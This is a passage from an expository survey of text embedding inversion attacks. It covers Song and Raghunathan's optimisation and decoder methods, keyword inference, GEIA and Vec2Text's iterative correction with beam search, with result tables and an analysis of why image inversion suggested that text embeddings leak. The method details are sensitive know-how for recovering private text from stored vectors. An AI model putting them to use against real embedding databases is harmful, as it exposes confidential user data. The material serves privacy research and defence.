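and suppose the embedding of a one-word text is simply its word vector. The secret text is C. An equal mix of A and B gives ½(1, 0) + ½(0, 1) = (0.5, 0.5), which matches the target exactly. The mismatch is zero, so the gradient is zero and the search stops. Rounding then returns A or B, and both are wrong. Any other mix with equal weights on A and B fits just as well, whatever weight is left for C. A search that starts with a third of the weight on each word is finished before its first step, with all three words tied.

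The *temperature* T controls how strongly the weights favour the highest-scoring word. Song and Raghunathan set it to 0.05, which gives a word about 7.4 times the weight of another whose score is 0.1 lower, compared with 1.1 times at a temperature of 1. The low temperature makes it easy for one word to dominate, but the equal mix of A and B is still possible because equal scores give equal weights at any temperature. Someone who re-embedded the rounded answer would at least notice that it doesn't match.

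A common remedy is the *Gumbel-softmax*, which adds random noise to the scores and gradually lowers the temperature, so that by the end nearly all the weight lies on one word. With it, Poerner and colleagues found phrases that scored higher than the ones from the captions, but they were hardly English because the objective didn't reward grammar. For a neuron that predicts the word "umbrella", the search returned "campbell lawn raincoat under an".

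Lowering the temperature can also discard the right word too early. Bäuerle and Wexler ran this kind of search on BERT, a transformer that Google published in 2018, changing a single word to activate one neuron. They also tried every word in the vocabulary and found that "hands" activated the neuron most. The search had given "hands" a very low weight early on and could not return to it. Its final candidates were the word fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron much.

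### Going through the average word vector

Song and Raghunathan tested four embedding models. They trained two themselves, a three-layer transformer and an LSTM, on sentences from novels, so that a sentence's vector would lie close to that of a neighbouring sentence and far from those of unrelated ones. An LSTM is a network that reads a sentence word by word, updating a running vector. The other two models were BERT and a lighter variant, ALBERT, each with 12 layers, whose hidden states they averaged into one vector. They attacked the embeddings of 100,000 sentences from other novels and scored the recovered words by F1, given here out of 100.

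The direct search with softmax mixtures scored 56.74 on the LSTM, 35.59 on the small transformer, 3.14 on ALBERT and 0.87 on BERT.

Song and Raghunathan explained the failure on BERT by pointing to a finding from the image work, that deeper layers are more abstract and harder to invert. They added that sentences with similar meanings may have nearly the same representation in a high layer, so the search finds synonyms or related words. The embeddings people share come from the top layer, so an attacker can't get a lower layer's output directly. But an attacker who has the model can learn to estimate that output from the higher layer, and Song and Raghunathan based their two-stage method on this.

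In the first stage, they ran 200,000 sentences of their own through the model. For each sentence, they recorded the final embedding and the plain average of its word vectors, taken from the lookup table before any layer had changed them. They then used least squares to fit a linear map M that predicts the average word vector from the final embedding. Applying M to a stolen embedding *z* gives M*z*, an estimate of the secret sentence's average word vector.

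The second stage works out which words have that average. Song and Raghunathan used *sparse coding*, which looks for weights *a_w* ≥ 0 that minimise

‖Σ *a_w* *v_w* − M*z*‖² + λ Σ *a_w*

The first term makes the weighted sum of word vectors match the estimate. The second, with λ = 0.1, penalises the total weight, which drives most of the weights to exactly zero. After each gradient step the program resets any negative weight to zero, and at the end it returns every word with a weight of at least 0.01.

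In a sentence of ten different words, each word contributes a tenth of the average and every other word in the vocabulary contributes nothing. The correct answer is therefore a mixture, and the program no longer has to turn a mixture into a single word. The toy vocabulary still causes trouble, but now the ambiguity is real, because the texts "A B" and "C" have the same average word vector, (0.5, 0.5). Both explanations use a total weight of 1, so the penalty cannot separate them.

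With longer vectors and short texts, such coincidences matter much less. Summers-Stay, Sutor and Li (2018), in *Representing Sets as Summed Semantic Vectors*, averaged vectors of 300 numbers from a dictionary of 100,000 words and tried to recover the words. Taking the dictionary words nearest to the average worked for only two words. Sparse decomposition with one fixed penalty worked for five, and a version that tried a range of penalties worked for 36. The limit depends on dictionary size and vector length. For a dictionary of 10,000 words, the theoretical limit is about 11 words for vectors of 100 numbers and 97 words for vectors of 600. These figures assume the exact average is known, but Song and Raghunathan had only an estimate of it.

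The two-stage method still made the attack on BERT effective. The table gives the F1 scores of both methods, with the map M trained either on sentences from novels, like the targets, or on 800,000 sentences from Wikipedia.

| Model | Direct search | Two stages, trained on novels | Two stages, trained on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 56.74 | 59.98 | 52.55 |
| Three-layer transformer | 35.59 | 62.76 | 57.08 |
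| BERT | 0.87 | 49.72 | 45.05 |
| ALBERT | 3.14 | 62.26 | 59.86 |

The LSTM gained little, and with the map trained on Wikipedia it did worse than with the direct search, which needs no training texts. BERT's embeddings evidently held words that the direct search had missed, much as the 2014 image search missed colours that a decoder could restore. It is less clear why the search missed them, because Song and Raghunathan scored only the recovered words, not how closely the recovered text's embedding matched the target. The search may have got stuck, found a different text with nearly the same embedding, or found a mixture that fitted well until the program rounded it.

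### How much depth explains

The jump from 0.87 to 49.72 doesn't isolate the effect of BERT's depth, because the second method changes more than the layer. It also replaces the softmax search with sparse coding, no longer tries to assign words to positions, and adds a map trained on 200,000 sentences. Song and Raghunathan also described a version that keeps the softmax search but targets an estimate of a lower layer. They reported no scores for that version, which would have shown how much the change of solver mattered.

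They ran both methods on embeddings averaged from different layers of BERT and ALBERT, starting with the word vectors and going up two layers at a time. The direct search became drastically less accurate in the higher layers. The solver was the same throughout, so depth caused this part of the failure. The two-stage method lost much less accuracy, and even with a linear map it could still recover at the top most of what it recovered near the bottom.

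So the lesson from images applied to the search, but only weakly to the information. The architecture probably explains some of this. Unlike AlexNet, whose layers shrink towards the end, BERT keeps a vector of the same size for every token at every layer. BERT's training also includes predicting missing words, for which the exact words nearby are useful.

Averaging the hidden states also makes reconstruction harder. Bäuerle and Wexler also tried to reconstruct a sentence from all the unaveraged hidden states of one BERT layer, using the Gumbel-softmax search and starting from a random sentence of the same length. This worked comparatively well, although later layers were consistently harder. Commas and small words such as "for" and "and" went wrong first. In some layers the search replaced "duties" with "interests" and "sites" with "venues", the kind of near-synonyms that Song and Raghunathan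 suspected. The demonstration used a single sentence, and Bäuerle and Wexler warn that their results were not fully reproducible. But if gradient descent can get this far with one vector per token, depth alone can hardly explain a score of 0.87, and averaging the sentence into one vector must account for part of it. Researchers returned to the effect of depth in 2025 and 2026, when they recovered prompts exactly from hidden states.

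### Decoders that return words without order

The decoders in Song and Raghunathan's study needed only black-box access and a collection of texts to embed.

The simpler of their two decoders predicts, independently for each word *w* in the vocabulary, the probability *p_w* that *w* occurs in the text. Its training loss is the sum of −log *p_w* over the words that do occur and −log(1 − *p_w*) over those that don't. If an embedding fits a sentence about a car but doesn't determine whether the word was "car" or "automobile", the two words may each get a probability below one half, and the decoder then leaves both out.

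The other decoder, which uses *multi-set prediction*, is a small LSTM that predicts one word at a time from the embedding and the words it has already predicted. At each step, its loss is the average of −log *p_w* over the words of the text that it has not yet predicted, so it can predict them in any order. After predicting "car", it can lower the probability of "automobile" and predict the other words in the sentence.

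| Model | Independent prediction (precision / recall / F1) | Multi-set prediction (precision / recall / F1) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 90.53 / 39.35 / 54.86 | 61.69 / 64.40 / 63.02 |
| Three-layer transformer | 81.18 / 26.07 / 39.47 | 53.59 / 55.72 / 54.63 |
| BERT | 89.70 / 36.80 / 52.19 | 60.21 / 59.31 / 59.76 |
| ALBERT | 95.92 / 48.71 / 64.61 | 76.77 / 72.05 / 74.33 |

For ALBERT, nearly all the words the independent decoder predicted were correct, but it recovered fewer than half of the words in the text. Multi-set prediction recovered more words, made more mistakes and had the higher F1 for every model. Training it on Wikipedia instead of novels lowered its F1 by only two points for ALBERT and four and a half for BERT.

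For three of the four models, all except the small transformer, multi-set prediction also beat both methods that use the model's weights. An attacker with less access could do better because the decoder learns from its training texts which words are common and which occur together. This makes the scores harder to interpret as leakage. Someone who guessed "the", "to" and "I" for every sentence in a novel would get some words right without looking at the embedding, and Song and Raghunathan gave no score for such guesses. As with SigLIP and SigLIP2, the differences between models are better evidence of leakage. The same decoder, trained on the same sentences, scored 20 points higher on ALBERT than on the small transformer.

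None of these methods tried to restore word order. Song and Raghunathan argued that recovering the set of words is enough to judge the privacy of short texts. They left recovering exact sequences as an open problem and suggested language modelling as a promising approach. Since the methods didn't aim to recover word order, their results don't show whether the embeddings contain it.

In *Vec2Sent*, Kerscher and Eger (2020) trained LSTM decoders to generate sentences of up to 15 tokens, word by word, from nine kinds of sentence embedding. They counted how often the decoder returned the exact sentence and how often it returned the right words in any order. With averages of plain word vectors, the decoder returned the right words most often but also scrambled their order most often. An average contains no word order, because adding the same vectors in a different order gives the same result,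 so the decoder ordered the words using what it had learned about English. In one example, a speaker named Stoller says "i'm not sure", and the decoder rearranged almost the same words into a sentence in which Stoller was sure.

Two of the trained encoders, LASER and InferSent, preserved almost all of that sentence in the right order, except for the name. The decoder replaced "Stoller" with "bernstein" when reconstructing from InferSent's embedding, because it had learned that a surname belongs there. Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT tuned for sentence embeddings, produced a loose paraphrase with few of the original words. It ranked first of the nine on practical tasks but seventh at exact recovery.

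Song and Raghunathan also tried to remove the words from the embeddings. They retrained their own two models together with a simulated attacker, rewarding the model when the attacker failed to predict the words. Inversion scores dropped by about 30%, but accuracy on four standard classification tasks also fell. Hiding the author's identity in the same way barely reduced accuracy. The words are apparently harder than the author's identity to separate from what makes the embeddings useful.

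### Why a sentence can't be blurred

Dosovitskiy and Brox could train their decoder on squared pixel error because the average of several images is also an image. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) notes that anyone can plot an arbitrary vector as an image, but that turning one into words is hard. If an embedding fits "the nurse called the doctor" and "the doctor called the nurse" equally well, a decoder can't output their average, because no sentence lies halfway between them.

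One could instead train a decoder with squared error to output word vectors. If it could not tell whether the word was "astronomer" or "physicist", it would output the average of their vectors. But Summers-Stay and colleagues observe that this average typically lies close to the vector for "astrophysicist", so rounding to the nearest word would return a word that was never a candidate. This is the toy vocabulary example in reverse, with A and B as the possible words and C as the answer.

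Text decoders therefore output a probability for each word. Suppose that, among the training texts with a given embedding, the next word is "nurse" in a share *q* of cases and "doctor" in the rest. If the decoder gives "nurse" the probability *p*, its expected loss is

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

which is lowest at *p* = *q*. The best possible decoder thus reports how often each word occurs. One can even regard this as the old average. Write "nurse" as (1, 0) and "doctor" as (0, 1), and the average over the training texts is (*q*, 1 − *q*). But a grey pixel can stay in the picture, whereas a decoder that has to produce a text must pick a word.

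When a decoder picks each word separately, the words may not fit together. In the example with the nurse and the doctor, both positions are fifty-fifty, so separate choices may give "the nurse called the nurse". Decoders that write sentences, like Song and Raghunathan's multi-set decoder, therefore make each choice depend on the earlier ones. Picking words also hides the uncertainty that would appear as blur in an image. A word the decoder chose with a probability of 51% looks the same as one it chose with 99%, so a reader has to check the probabilities or sample several texts to tell them apart.

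### Guessing a few words instead of a whole text

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Risks of General-Purpose Language Models*, also knew the image work but drew a more cautious conclusion from it. They argued that gradient methods don't work on discrete tokens, and that an attacker with black-box access doesn't know the model's vocabulary. So instead of reconstructing whole texts, they trained classifiers to choose among a limited number of answers. They tested eight language models, including BERT and GPT-2.

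In their *pattern reconstruction*, the attacker knows the format of the text. A Chinese citizen ID, for instance, consists of six digits for the place of residence, eight for the date of birth and four others. The attacker can generate any number of random IDs, embed them, and train separate classifiers for the year, month and day. These classifiers recovered the complete date of birth in 21.9% of cases from BERT embeddings and in 48.8% from the embeddings of Transformer-XL, another language model. Random guessing would succeed in about 0.01% of cases. For genome sequences of 20 letters, the classifiers were much more accurate near the two ends than in the middle.

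Pan and colleagues' attack on ID numbers and genomes relied on the structure of the text, but their second attack, *keyword inference*, allowed arbitrary sentences. Song and Raghunathan's claim that their own work differed by assuming no structure is therefore fair only for the first attack. Keyword inference predicts whether a medical description contains a word such as "ankle". Half of the test descriptions contained the keyword, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack on BERT was right more than 99% of the time when it had similar medical texts to train on, and about 75% of the time when it had only restaurant reviews. Reaching 75% required a special training method to transfer what the attack had learned from one subject to the other. An ordinary classifier trained on the reviews was sometimes no better than guessing. Song and Raghunathan's performance dropped far less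 when they switched from novels to Wikipedia, perhaps because they had 800,000 training sentences, while Pan and colleagues had a few thousand.

Testing an embedding for many keywords, one at a time, comes close to recovering the set of words in the text. Pan and colleagues tested for 50 medical words and ranked them by probability. For a description of the removal of a malignant growth from the trunk, arms or legs, the top three were "arm", "trunk" and "malignant".

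They had also tried an ordinary decoder, an LSTM meant to write out the whole description. Its training loss fell almost to zero, but on new embeddings it only repeated some random word. They took this as a sign of how hard it is to recover text from an embedding, but the decoder's design is a more likely cause. It was bidirectional, so it processed its input from both ends, and during training that input included the correct sentence. If the backward half gave it access to each next word before it had to predict that word, it could reach a perfect training score without using the embedding, and would then fail when the sentence wasn't supplied. Kerscher and Eger used a forward-only LSTM, which, with 1.4 million training sentences, produced readable text even from Sentence-BERT embeddings.

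## Why image results led researchers to expect text embeddings to leak

By the end of 2020, researchers could recover half or more of the words behind a sentence embedding, usually without their order. In 2023, Morris and colleagues set out to recover whole texts, word for word, from the kind of embeddings companies were storing for search. Little published work on text suggested this was possible. The main precedent they cited was work on images by Mahendran and Vedaldi and by Dosovitskiy and Brox.

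### Numbers that nobody can read

Many people expected text embeddings not to leak. Song and Raghunathan wrote in 2020 that it is tempting to think embeddings are safer to share than text, because each is "simply a vector of real numbers". To protect the text, some systems at the time computed embeddings on the user's device and sent only those to a service provider. Xiao (2026) reports in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* that people still widely assume embeddings are safe and irreversible.

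The company behind Cursor, an AI code editor, stores embeddings of its customers' code in a remote database, along with file paths and line numbers. A reply in *Codebase Indexing*, a thread on Cursor's forum, explains this and adds that the database holds none of the code, which is true only if a vector doesn't count as a copy. The company was more careful on its security page, quoted by Willison (2025). It conceded that an intruder could learn things about the code from the vectors, but believed that reversing them would be somewhat difficult, partly because known attacks had worked on short strings embedded in big vectors. Embedding inversion also appears in OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, part of a list of security risks for applications built on language models.

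Jack Morris, the first author of the 2023 paper, wrote about the assumption in The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?*, a 2024 essay for general readers. In his example of how it arises, an engineer stores vectors for confidential customer documents with an outside firm. The database fills with random-looking numbers, and the engineer reasons that the text itself has never left the company. Morris then asks what would happen if someone hacked the database or the firm wanted to sell the data to advertisers.

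Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder turned AlexNet's features into pictures, even though those features look as random to a person as text embeddings do. It is therefore a mistake to judge whether text embeddings leak by whether a person can read them.

### Image inversion becomes an attack

Mahendran and Vedaldi, and later Dosovitskiy and Brox, inverted networks to understand them, so they could use anything that helped, including the network's weights and training images. An attacker usually has access to less. Yang, Chang and Liang (2019) asked whether a learned decoder would still work under an attacker's conditions in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*.

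In the main example, the attacker sees the scores that a face recognition network gave to someone's photograph and wants to reconstruct the face. The attacker can send pictures to the network but doesn't have its weights or training photographs. The scores may be incomplete, because services often release only the highest few.

Yang and colleagues replaced the missing training photographs with public ones. Their network recognised 530 people. They trained the decoder on 195,727 photographs of 9,881 celebrities, after removing everyone the two collections had in common. To deal with incomplete scores, they set all but the *m* largest scores to zero during the decoder's training as well. With *m* = 2, for example,

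(0.6, 0.05, 0.06, 0.2, 0.09) becomes (0.6, 0, 0, 0.2, 0)

The decoder produced recognisable faces of people who were not in its training data, even when given only the 10 highest of 530 scores. A decoder trained on small pictures of animals and vehicles did much worse, so the choice of public training images mattered.

For one photograph of a face in profile, the decoder returned a frontal face with 10 or 50 scores and a profile only with 100. With few scores, the pose came from the celebrity photographs. The wrong pose hardly matters to an attacker who only wants to identify the person.

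### The argument from images to text

In their introduction, Morris and colleagues concede that inverting a neural network exactly is generally hard and sometimes impossible, but argue that pairs of inputs and outputs are often enough to approximate the inverse. As evidence, they cite earlier work that recovered images, with some loss, from a classifier's final scores. For text they cite only Song and Raghunathan, who they say recovered an approximate bag of words from shallow networks. "Shallow" is a little unfair, since two of the four models in that study, BERT and ALBERT, have 12 layers.

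The essay in The Gradient puts the argument as a question: "If inversion is possible for image representations, then why can't it work for text?" The argument requires that image networks keep detail their task doesn't need, and that text encoders are similar enough to do the same. If both are true, text embeddings probably contain more of the text than search needs, and a decoder may be able to recover it.

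The evidence supports the first premise fairly well. One of the pictures that Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted was an abstract pattern belonging to none of the 1,000 classes, and its distinctive features were still visible in reconstructions from very deep layers. Dosovitskiy and Brox pointed out that the fully connected layers need not preserve colours or positions, yet their reconstructions recovered both. Position is the stronger example, because moving an apple across the picture doesn't change its class, while their recoloured apples showed that colour can matter a lot for classification.

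But the same papers found that reconstructions get worse with depth, which is the lesson Song and Raghunathan took from them. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) list the abstractness of deep layers among the traditional reasons for thinking that nobody could recover a prompt from a language model's hidden states. They then recovered most of the tokens of a 4,112-token prompt from a middle layer of Llama 3. So one could cite the image work to argue that text embeddings would leak or that they wouldn't, depending on whether a blurry image with the object in the right place counts as a successful reconstruction.

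The second premise is shakier. Both kinds of network are stacks of layers fitted by gradient descent, and nobody designed either kind to resist inversion. Their training differs, though. Every photograph of a flamingo has the same correct label, so a classifier gains nothing by distinguishing one flamingo from another. Song and Raghunathan describe a common way of training sentence encoders, which takes a sentence *a*, a partner *b* (such as the next sentence in a book) and a set of random other sentences. Training maximises the logarithm of

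exp(φ(*b*)·φ(*a*)) / Σ exp(φ(*x*)·φ(*a*))

where the sum runs over *b* and the random sentences. The ratio is large when the vector for *a* fits its partner much better than it fits the others. A name or an unusual word that occurs in both sentences helps a lot here, so the encoder has a reason to keep it.

One can't safely work out what an encoder keeps from its training objective alone. Training against random sentences is less likely to make an encoder keep word order than names. If a training sentence is "the nurse called the doctor", the random sentences will hardly ever include "the doctor called the nurse", so the encoder can do well without distinguishing the two. This suggests that names should survive better than order, but in Kerscher and Eger's example from 2020, two encoders trained in other ways kept the order of a sentence and lost the name.

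Morris and colleagues found more direct evidence by adding random noise to every number in the embeddings of GTR-base, a model built for search. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced search quality by about 2%, but it reduced the BLEU score of their reconstructions to 13% of its original value. Recovering the exact wording evidently depended on differences too small to matter much for search. The embeddings therefore kept detail that their task could do without, which supports the conclusion of the argument from images.

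It also shows a contrast with AlexNet, whose FC6 features still produced nearly the same image after Dosovitskiy and Brox reduced each feature to on or off. The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because Morris and colleagues trained their decoder only on clean embeddings, and they note that training it on noisy ones might help.

### Counting the bits

The essay in The Gradient also compares the size of a short text with the size of its embedding. By this comparison, text looks much easier to recover than images.

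A 227 × 227 colour image has 154,587 colour values of 8 bits each. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 32,000 takes log₂ 32,000, or about 15 bits. Networks commonly use 32 bits to store each number in a representation.

| | Input | Representation | Bits of representation per bit of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and its 1,000 class scores | 1,236,696 bits | 32,000 bits | 0.026 |
| Text of 32 tokens and its embedding of 768 numbers | about 480 bits | 24,576 bits | about 51 |

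There are 2^1,236,696 possible images but at most 2^32,000 different sets of scores. On average, then, at least 2^1,204,696 images share each set of scores, so no decoder can recover every image exactly from its scores. There are only about 2^480 texts of 32 tokens, far fewer than the number of possible vectors, so each text could have its own vector, and the counts alone don't rule out recovering every short text exactly.

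The raw counts exaggerate the difference. Nearly all possible images are meaningless static, and photographs compress well. At one bit per pixel, a photograph would take 51,529 bits, still more than 32,000. But the image decoders recovered blurry versions from the class scores, and those need far fewer bits. Text compresses too. If a language model can encode a typical text at five bits per token, 32 tokens take 160 bits instead of 480.

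Not every bit of the embedding is usable, either. The last binary digits of a 32-bit number are probably too sensitive to small errors for a decoder to rely on. If, pessimistically, only one bit of each number is reliable, the remaining 768 bits could still hold 32 tokens, but their limit would be about 51, compared with about 1,638 for the full 24,576 bits. Morris acknowledges that a vector of fixed size can't hold texts of unlimited length, and some embedding models accept thousands of tokens. Cursor's point about short strings and big vectors is therefore fair, but the company would need to know how many bits are usable to say what length of code is safe.

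The bit count also doesn't show that an encoder uses its full capacity. An encoder that repeated the text's token count 768 times would fill all 24,576 bits without preserving any words. The plain average of the word vectors is a more realistic example, since it can be the same size as any other embedding but doesn't preserve word order. AlexNet's FC6 probably had unused capacity too, judging by Dosovitskiy and Brox's autoencoders.

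### What the data processing inequality implies

Morris also appeals to the *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory. Let *H*(*X*) be the average number of bits needed to identify a text *X*, and *H*(*X* | *Z*) the average number still needed by someone who knows its embedding *Z*. The difference between them,

*I*(*X*; *Z*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Z*)

is the information that the embedding carries about the text. If a decoder computes a reconstruction *X̂* from *Z* without any other access to *X*, then

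*I*(*X*; *X̂*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *H*(*X*)

The first inequality implies that if a decoder is more accurate than its prior alone would allow, the extra information must have come from the embedding. But a bad reconstruction puts no upper limit on what the embedding holds, because *I*(*X*; *X̂*) can be small while *I*(*X*; *Z*) is large.

The inequality also applies between layers. A layer that receives only the previous layer's output can't carry more information about the text than that output does. Song and Raghunathan's map from BERT's final embedding to an estimated average word vector therefore added no information about the sentence, but it helped because it put the information into a form their solver could use.

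A network can still preserve all the information in its input, since *I*(*X*; *Z*) equals *H*(*X*) whenever no two texts share an embedding. But Morris's essay argues that a text embedding can't retain everything in the input after many layers of ReLU, a common step that replaces every negative number with zero.

That doesn't follow. A ReLU does turn −1 and −3 into the same number. But if the only values that ever reach it are 3, 1 and −2, it outputs 3, 1 and 0, which are still distinct. A network can also keep a negative value by computing its opposite in a second neuron, since

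*a* = max(0, *a*) − max(0, −*a*)

Recovering text from an embedding depends on whether different texts end up with the same vector. The essay reports that Morris and colleagues never saw this happen, and their method, Vec2Text, recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. Nikolaou and colleagues' injectivity proof also shows that a deep language model need not lose any of its input.

Different inputs can still have similar representations. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work in which this happened with the embeddings of texts that had no words in common. Mahendran and Vedaldi discuss a counterpart in images, where added noise can give any two pictures nearly identical SIFT features. They point out that such noise is very unlikely in a real photograph, so even a simple prior helps exclude these false matches.

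The inequality doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract. *How Harvey Secures Embeddings at Scale* (Hussain, 2026), a post from a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, compares embeddings with cryptographic hashes. A good 512-bit hash function gives practically every text anyone will ever write its own value, so hardly any information is lost in the sense the inequality measures. Yet the only known way to recover a text from such a hash is to guess the text and compare the hashes. If the guess is wrong by one comma, its hash looks completely unrelated, so the attacker doesn't learn that the guess was close.

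An attacker who has an embedding can usually tell when a guess is nearly right, because training places similar texts close together and the guess's vector is therefore near the target. Hussain concludes that companies should protect embeddings as carefully as the text itself. The closeness of similar texts, which Vec2Text relies on, is a strong reason to expect leaks. It comes from what text embeddings are for, so it doesn't depend on image results.

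The image work was good evidence that anyone who can collect enough examples can recover something recognisable from unreadable vectors. It gave little reason to expect exact recovery, which nobody had achieved from the deep layers of an image classifier. Inexact recovery may not matter much for photographs, because a blurred face can still identify someone, but a wrong sum in a contract changes its terms. Only experiments on text could show whether embeddings keep such details, and for texts of what length.

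## Recovering whole sentences by guessing and re-embedding, 2023

Two groups tried to recover whole sentences in 2023. Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, trained a decoder that writes the sentence in one pass. Morris and colleagues started with a similar decoder but found that it never got a text exactly right. They added a loop in which the program embeds its guess, compares the result with the target embedding and tries again.

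### Decoders that write a sentence in one pass

Li and colleagues called their method GEIA, short for generative embedding inversion attack. Its decoder is GPT-2, a language model that writes from left to right. GPT-2 normally receives one vector per token. Li and colleagues put the sentence embedding in front of these, as if it were the vector of an extra first token, and added a linear layer where its length didn't fit. For a sentence of tokens *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ with embedding *z*, training minimises

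−Σ log *p*(*w*ₜ | *z*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁)

During training, the decoder receives the true earlier tokens, but afterwards it receives only *z* and the tokens it has already generated. Kerscher and Eger's LSTMs generated sentences in much the same way in 2020.

The formula also shows how such a decoder acquires a prior. Each probability depends on both the embedding and the earlier tokens. If the embedding doesn't determine the next token, the decoder can only predict what usually follows, as any language model does. In one test, the original sentence was a question about the population of Fresno in 2010. The decoder failed to name Fresno in 7 of 10 attempts, and most of the results were fluent and on topic, resembling "What was the population of the city in 2010?"

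Li and colleagues measured how much text a prior could recover without the embedding, which Song and Raghunathan had not done. They tuned another GPT-2 on the same collection of chat messages and gave it the first word of each message and the whole conversation before it. It recovered about 23% of the words. GEIA, with the embedding, recovered between 60% and 72%, depending on which of five embedding models was used. Most of what GEIA got right must therefore have come from the embedding.

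Names were harder to recover. GEIA recovered 28% to 56% of the named entities (people, places and so on) in the chat messages, but only 15% to 18% of those in sentences from Wikipedia. The decoder may have done better on the chat messages partly because it had fewer names to choose from, since the chat collection contains 1,425 different names and the Wikipedia collection 46,567. Song and Raghunathan's two decoders, retrained on the same data, recovered less than 3% in either collection. They did somewhat better in a replication, *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues, 2025), which otherwise closely matched the GEIA results.

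Li and colleagues thought exact inversion was impossible in principle because different sets of token vectors can have the same average. But this would rule out exact inversion only if two actual texts produced such sets, and few of the possible sets come from actual texts.

Morris and colleagues used a different one-pass decoder, which they called the base model. They started from T5, a pretrained encoder-decoder transformer, and expanded the embedding into 16 vectors instead of using it as one. They trained the model on five million Wikipedia passages, cut to 32 tokens and embedded with GTR-base. On new passages it reached a BLEU score of 31.9 and a token F1 of 67, with no exact matches. A GPT-2 decoder in the style of GEIA scored a BLEU of 1.0 in the same test. Neither decoder re-embeds anything, so the gap must come from their design or training.

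### Close to the target and still wrong

The base model's guesses had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the target, which would count as close in search. Texts on the same subject have similar embeddings, so a guess with the right subject and two thirds of the right words is almost certain to be fairly near the target. But a cosine of 0.91 corresponds to an angle of about 24 degrees, and a great many other texts have embeddings that near to the target.

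A one-pass decoder also never computes this angle. It is trained to give each next token a high probability, and no step checks whether the finished sentence has the right embedding. If it writes a wrong word early, it chooses later words to fit that word.

One remedy is to generate several texts and keep the one whose embedding is closest to the target. When Morris and colleagues tried this with the base model's most probable texts, BLEU rose only from 31.9 to 34.5, and 1% of texts were recovered exactly. With randomly sampled texts, BLEU fell to 25.3. Usually none of the candidates was good enough, so the researchers needed a way to use the difference between a candidate's embedding and the target to write a better text.

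### Correcting the guess

Their method, Vec2Text, works as follows for a target embedding *z*.

1. The base model writes a first guess, *x̂*.
2. The program embeds the guess to get φ(*x̂*).
3. A second network, the *corrector*, receives the target *z*, the guess's embedding φ(*x̂*) and the difference *z* − φ(*x̂*), together with the tokens of the guess.
4. The corrector writes a complete new text, and the program goes back to step 2.

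The corrector is another T5. Small networks expand each of the three vectors into 16, so for a guess of 32 tokens its input is 3 × 16 + 32 = 80 vectors. The difference can be computed from the other two vectors, but including it gives the corrector a direct representation of the change in the embedding that the new text should produce.

The German glass artist in the earlier example was born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The first guess had the name right but gave a plausible but wrong birth date and birthplace, "11 August 1974 in Erlangen". Its cosine similarity to the target was 0.85. After three corrections, the text was exact.

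Morris and colleagues ran the base model on the training passages, embedded its guesses and trained the corrector to output the original passages. The training included only first guesses, but the corrector can still improve its own later ones. They suggest this is because the first guesses varied widely in quality, and some were already very close to the original.

A single chain of corrections can get stuck, so the full method keeps several texts at once, which Morris and colleagues call *sequence-level beam search*. With a beam width of *b*, the corrector writes *b* new versions of each of the *b* current texts. The program embeds all *b*² candidates, each a complete text, and keeps the *b* different ones closest to the target embedding *z*. Ordinary beam search instead compares unfinished sentences by their probability.

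The widest beam Morris and colleagues used was 8, which means embedding up to 64 candidates in each round and 3,200 in 50 rounds. For 32-token texts, that is about 102,000 tokens. At the 2023 embedding price they give, $0.0001 per thousand tokens, an attacker would pay about one cent for each text recovered.

### A decoder proposes and distance decides

Vec2Text combines the two image methods that Morris and colleagues had cited as their motivation. Like Dosovitskiy and Brox, they trained a decoder on pairs of inputs and representations. Like Mahendran and Vedaldi, they searched separately for each target, looking for the input whose representation fits it best:

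*x̂* = the text *x* that maximises cos(φ(*x*), *z*)

The image search needed the gradient of the mismatch to determine how to change each pixel. Vec2Text replaces the gradient with the corrector, which was trained on examples of which edits tend to go with which differences between embeddings. Morris's essay in The Gradient calls this "learned optimization". Each step turns one complete text into another, so the search never produces a mixture of words that has to be rounded to actual words. Vec2Text needs only black-box access to the embedding model, but it has to query the model throughout the search.

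The objective has no penalty for unnatural text, unlike that of Mahendran and Vedaldi. Instead, the prior comes from the corrector, which was trained on ordinary passages and so rarely proposes a meaningless string of tokens. The program tests only the strings the corrector proposes.

Re-embedding also provides a check on that prior. When Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder coloured the grass green from greyscale features, nothing in the features showed whether the colour was right. If the base model wrongly writes "Erlangen", the program can embed the sentence and find that the result doesn't match the target embedding. A detail the decoder invents stays in the text only if it barely changes the embedding or if the search finds nothing better. Morris and colleagues also assume that a guess is correct if its embedding has a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with the target.

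To test how much it helps to compare each guess's embedding with the target, they trained a corrector that could edit the text but didn't receive the embedding of its latest guess. After 50 rounds without beam search, it had recovered 4.2% of texts exactly, compared with 52.0% for the corrector with feedback, so repeated editing alone evidently helps little.

The quality of the first guess mattered little. After 20 rounds, the method recovered 51.6% of texts when it started from the base model's guess, 50.0% when it started from random tokens and 49.8% when it started from the word "the" repeated 32 times. In the image searches, by contrast, the starting point helped determine which of many matching pictures the search produced. If only one natural text fits an embedding closely, the starting point affects how long the search takes but should not change the result.

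### How much it recovered

The table gives the results of Morris and colleagues for GTR embeddings of 32-token Wikipedia passages.

| Method | BLEU | Token F1 | Exact match | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.9 | 67 | 0.0% | 0.91 |
| 1 correction | 50.7 | 80 | 0.0% | 0.96 |
| 20 corrections | 83.9 | 96 | 40.2% | 0.99 |
| 50 corrections | 85.4 | 97 | 40.6% | 0.99 |
| 50 corrections with beam search | 97.3 | 99 | 92.0% | 0.99 |

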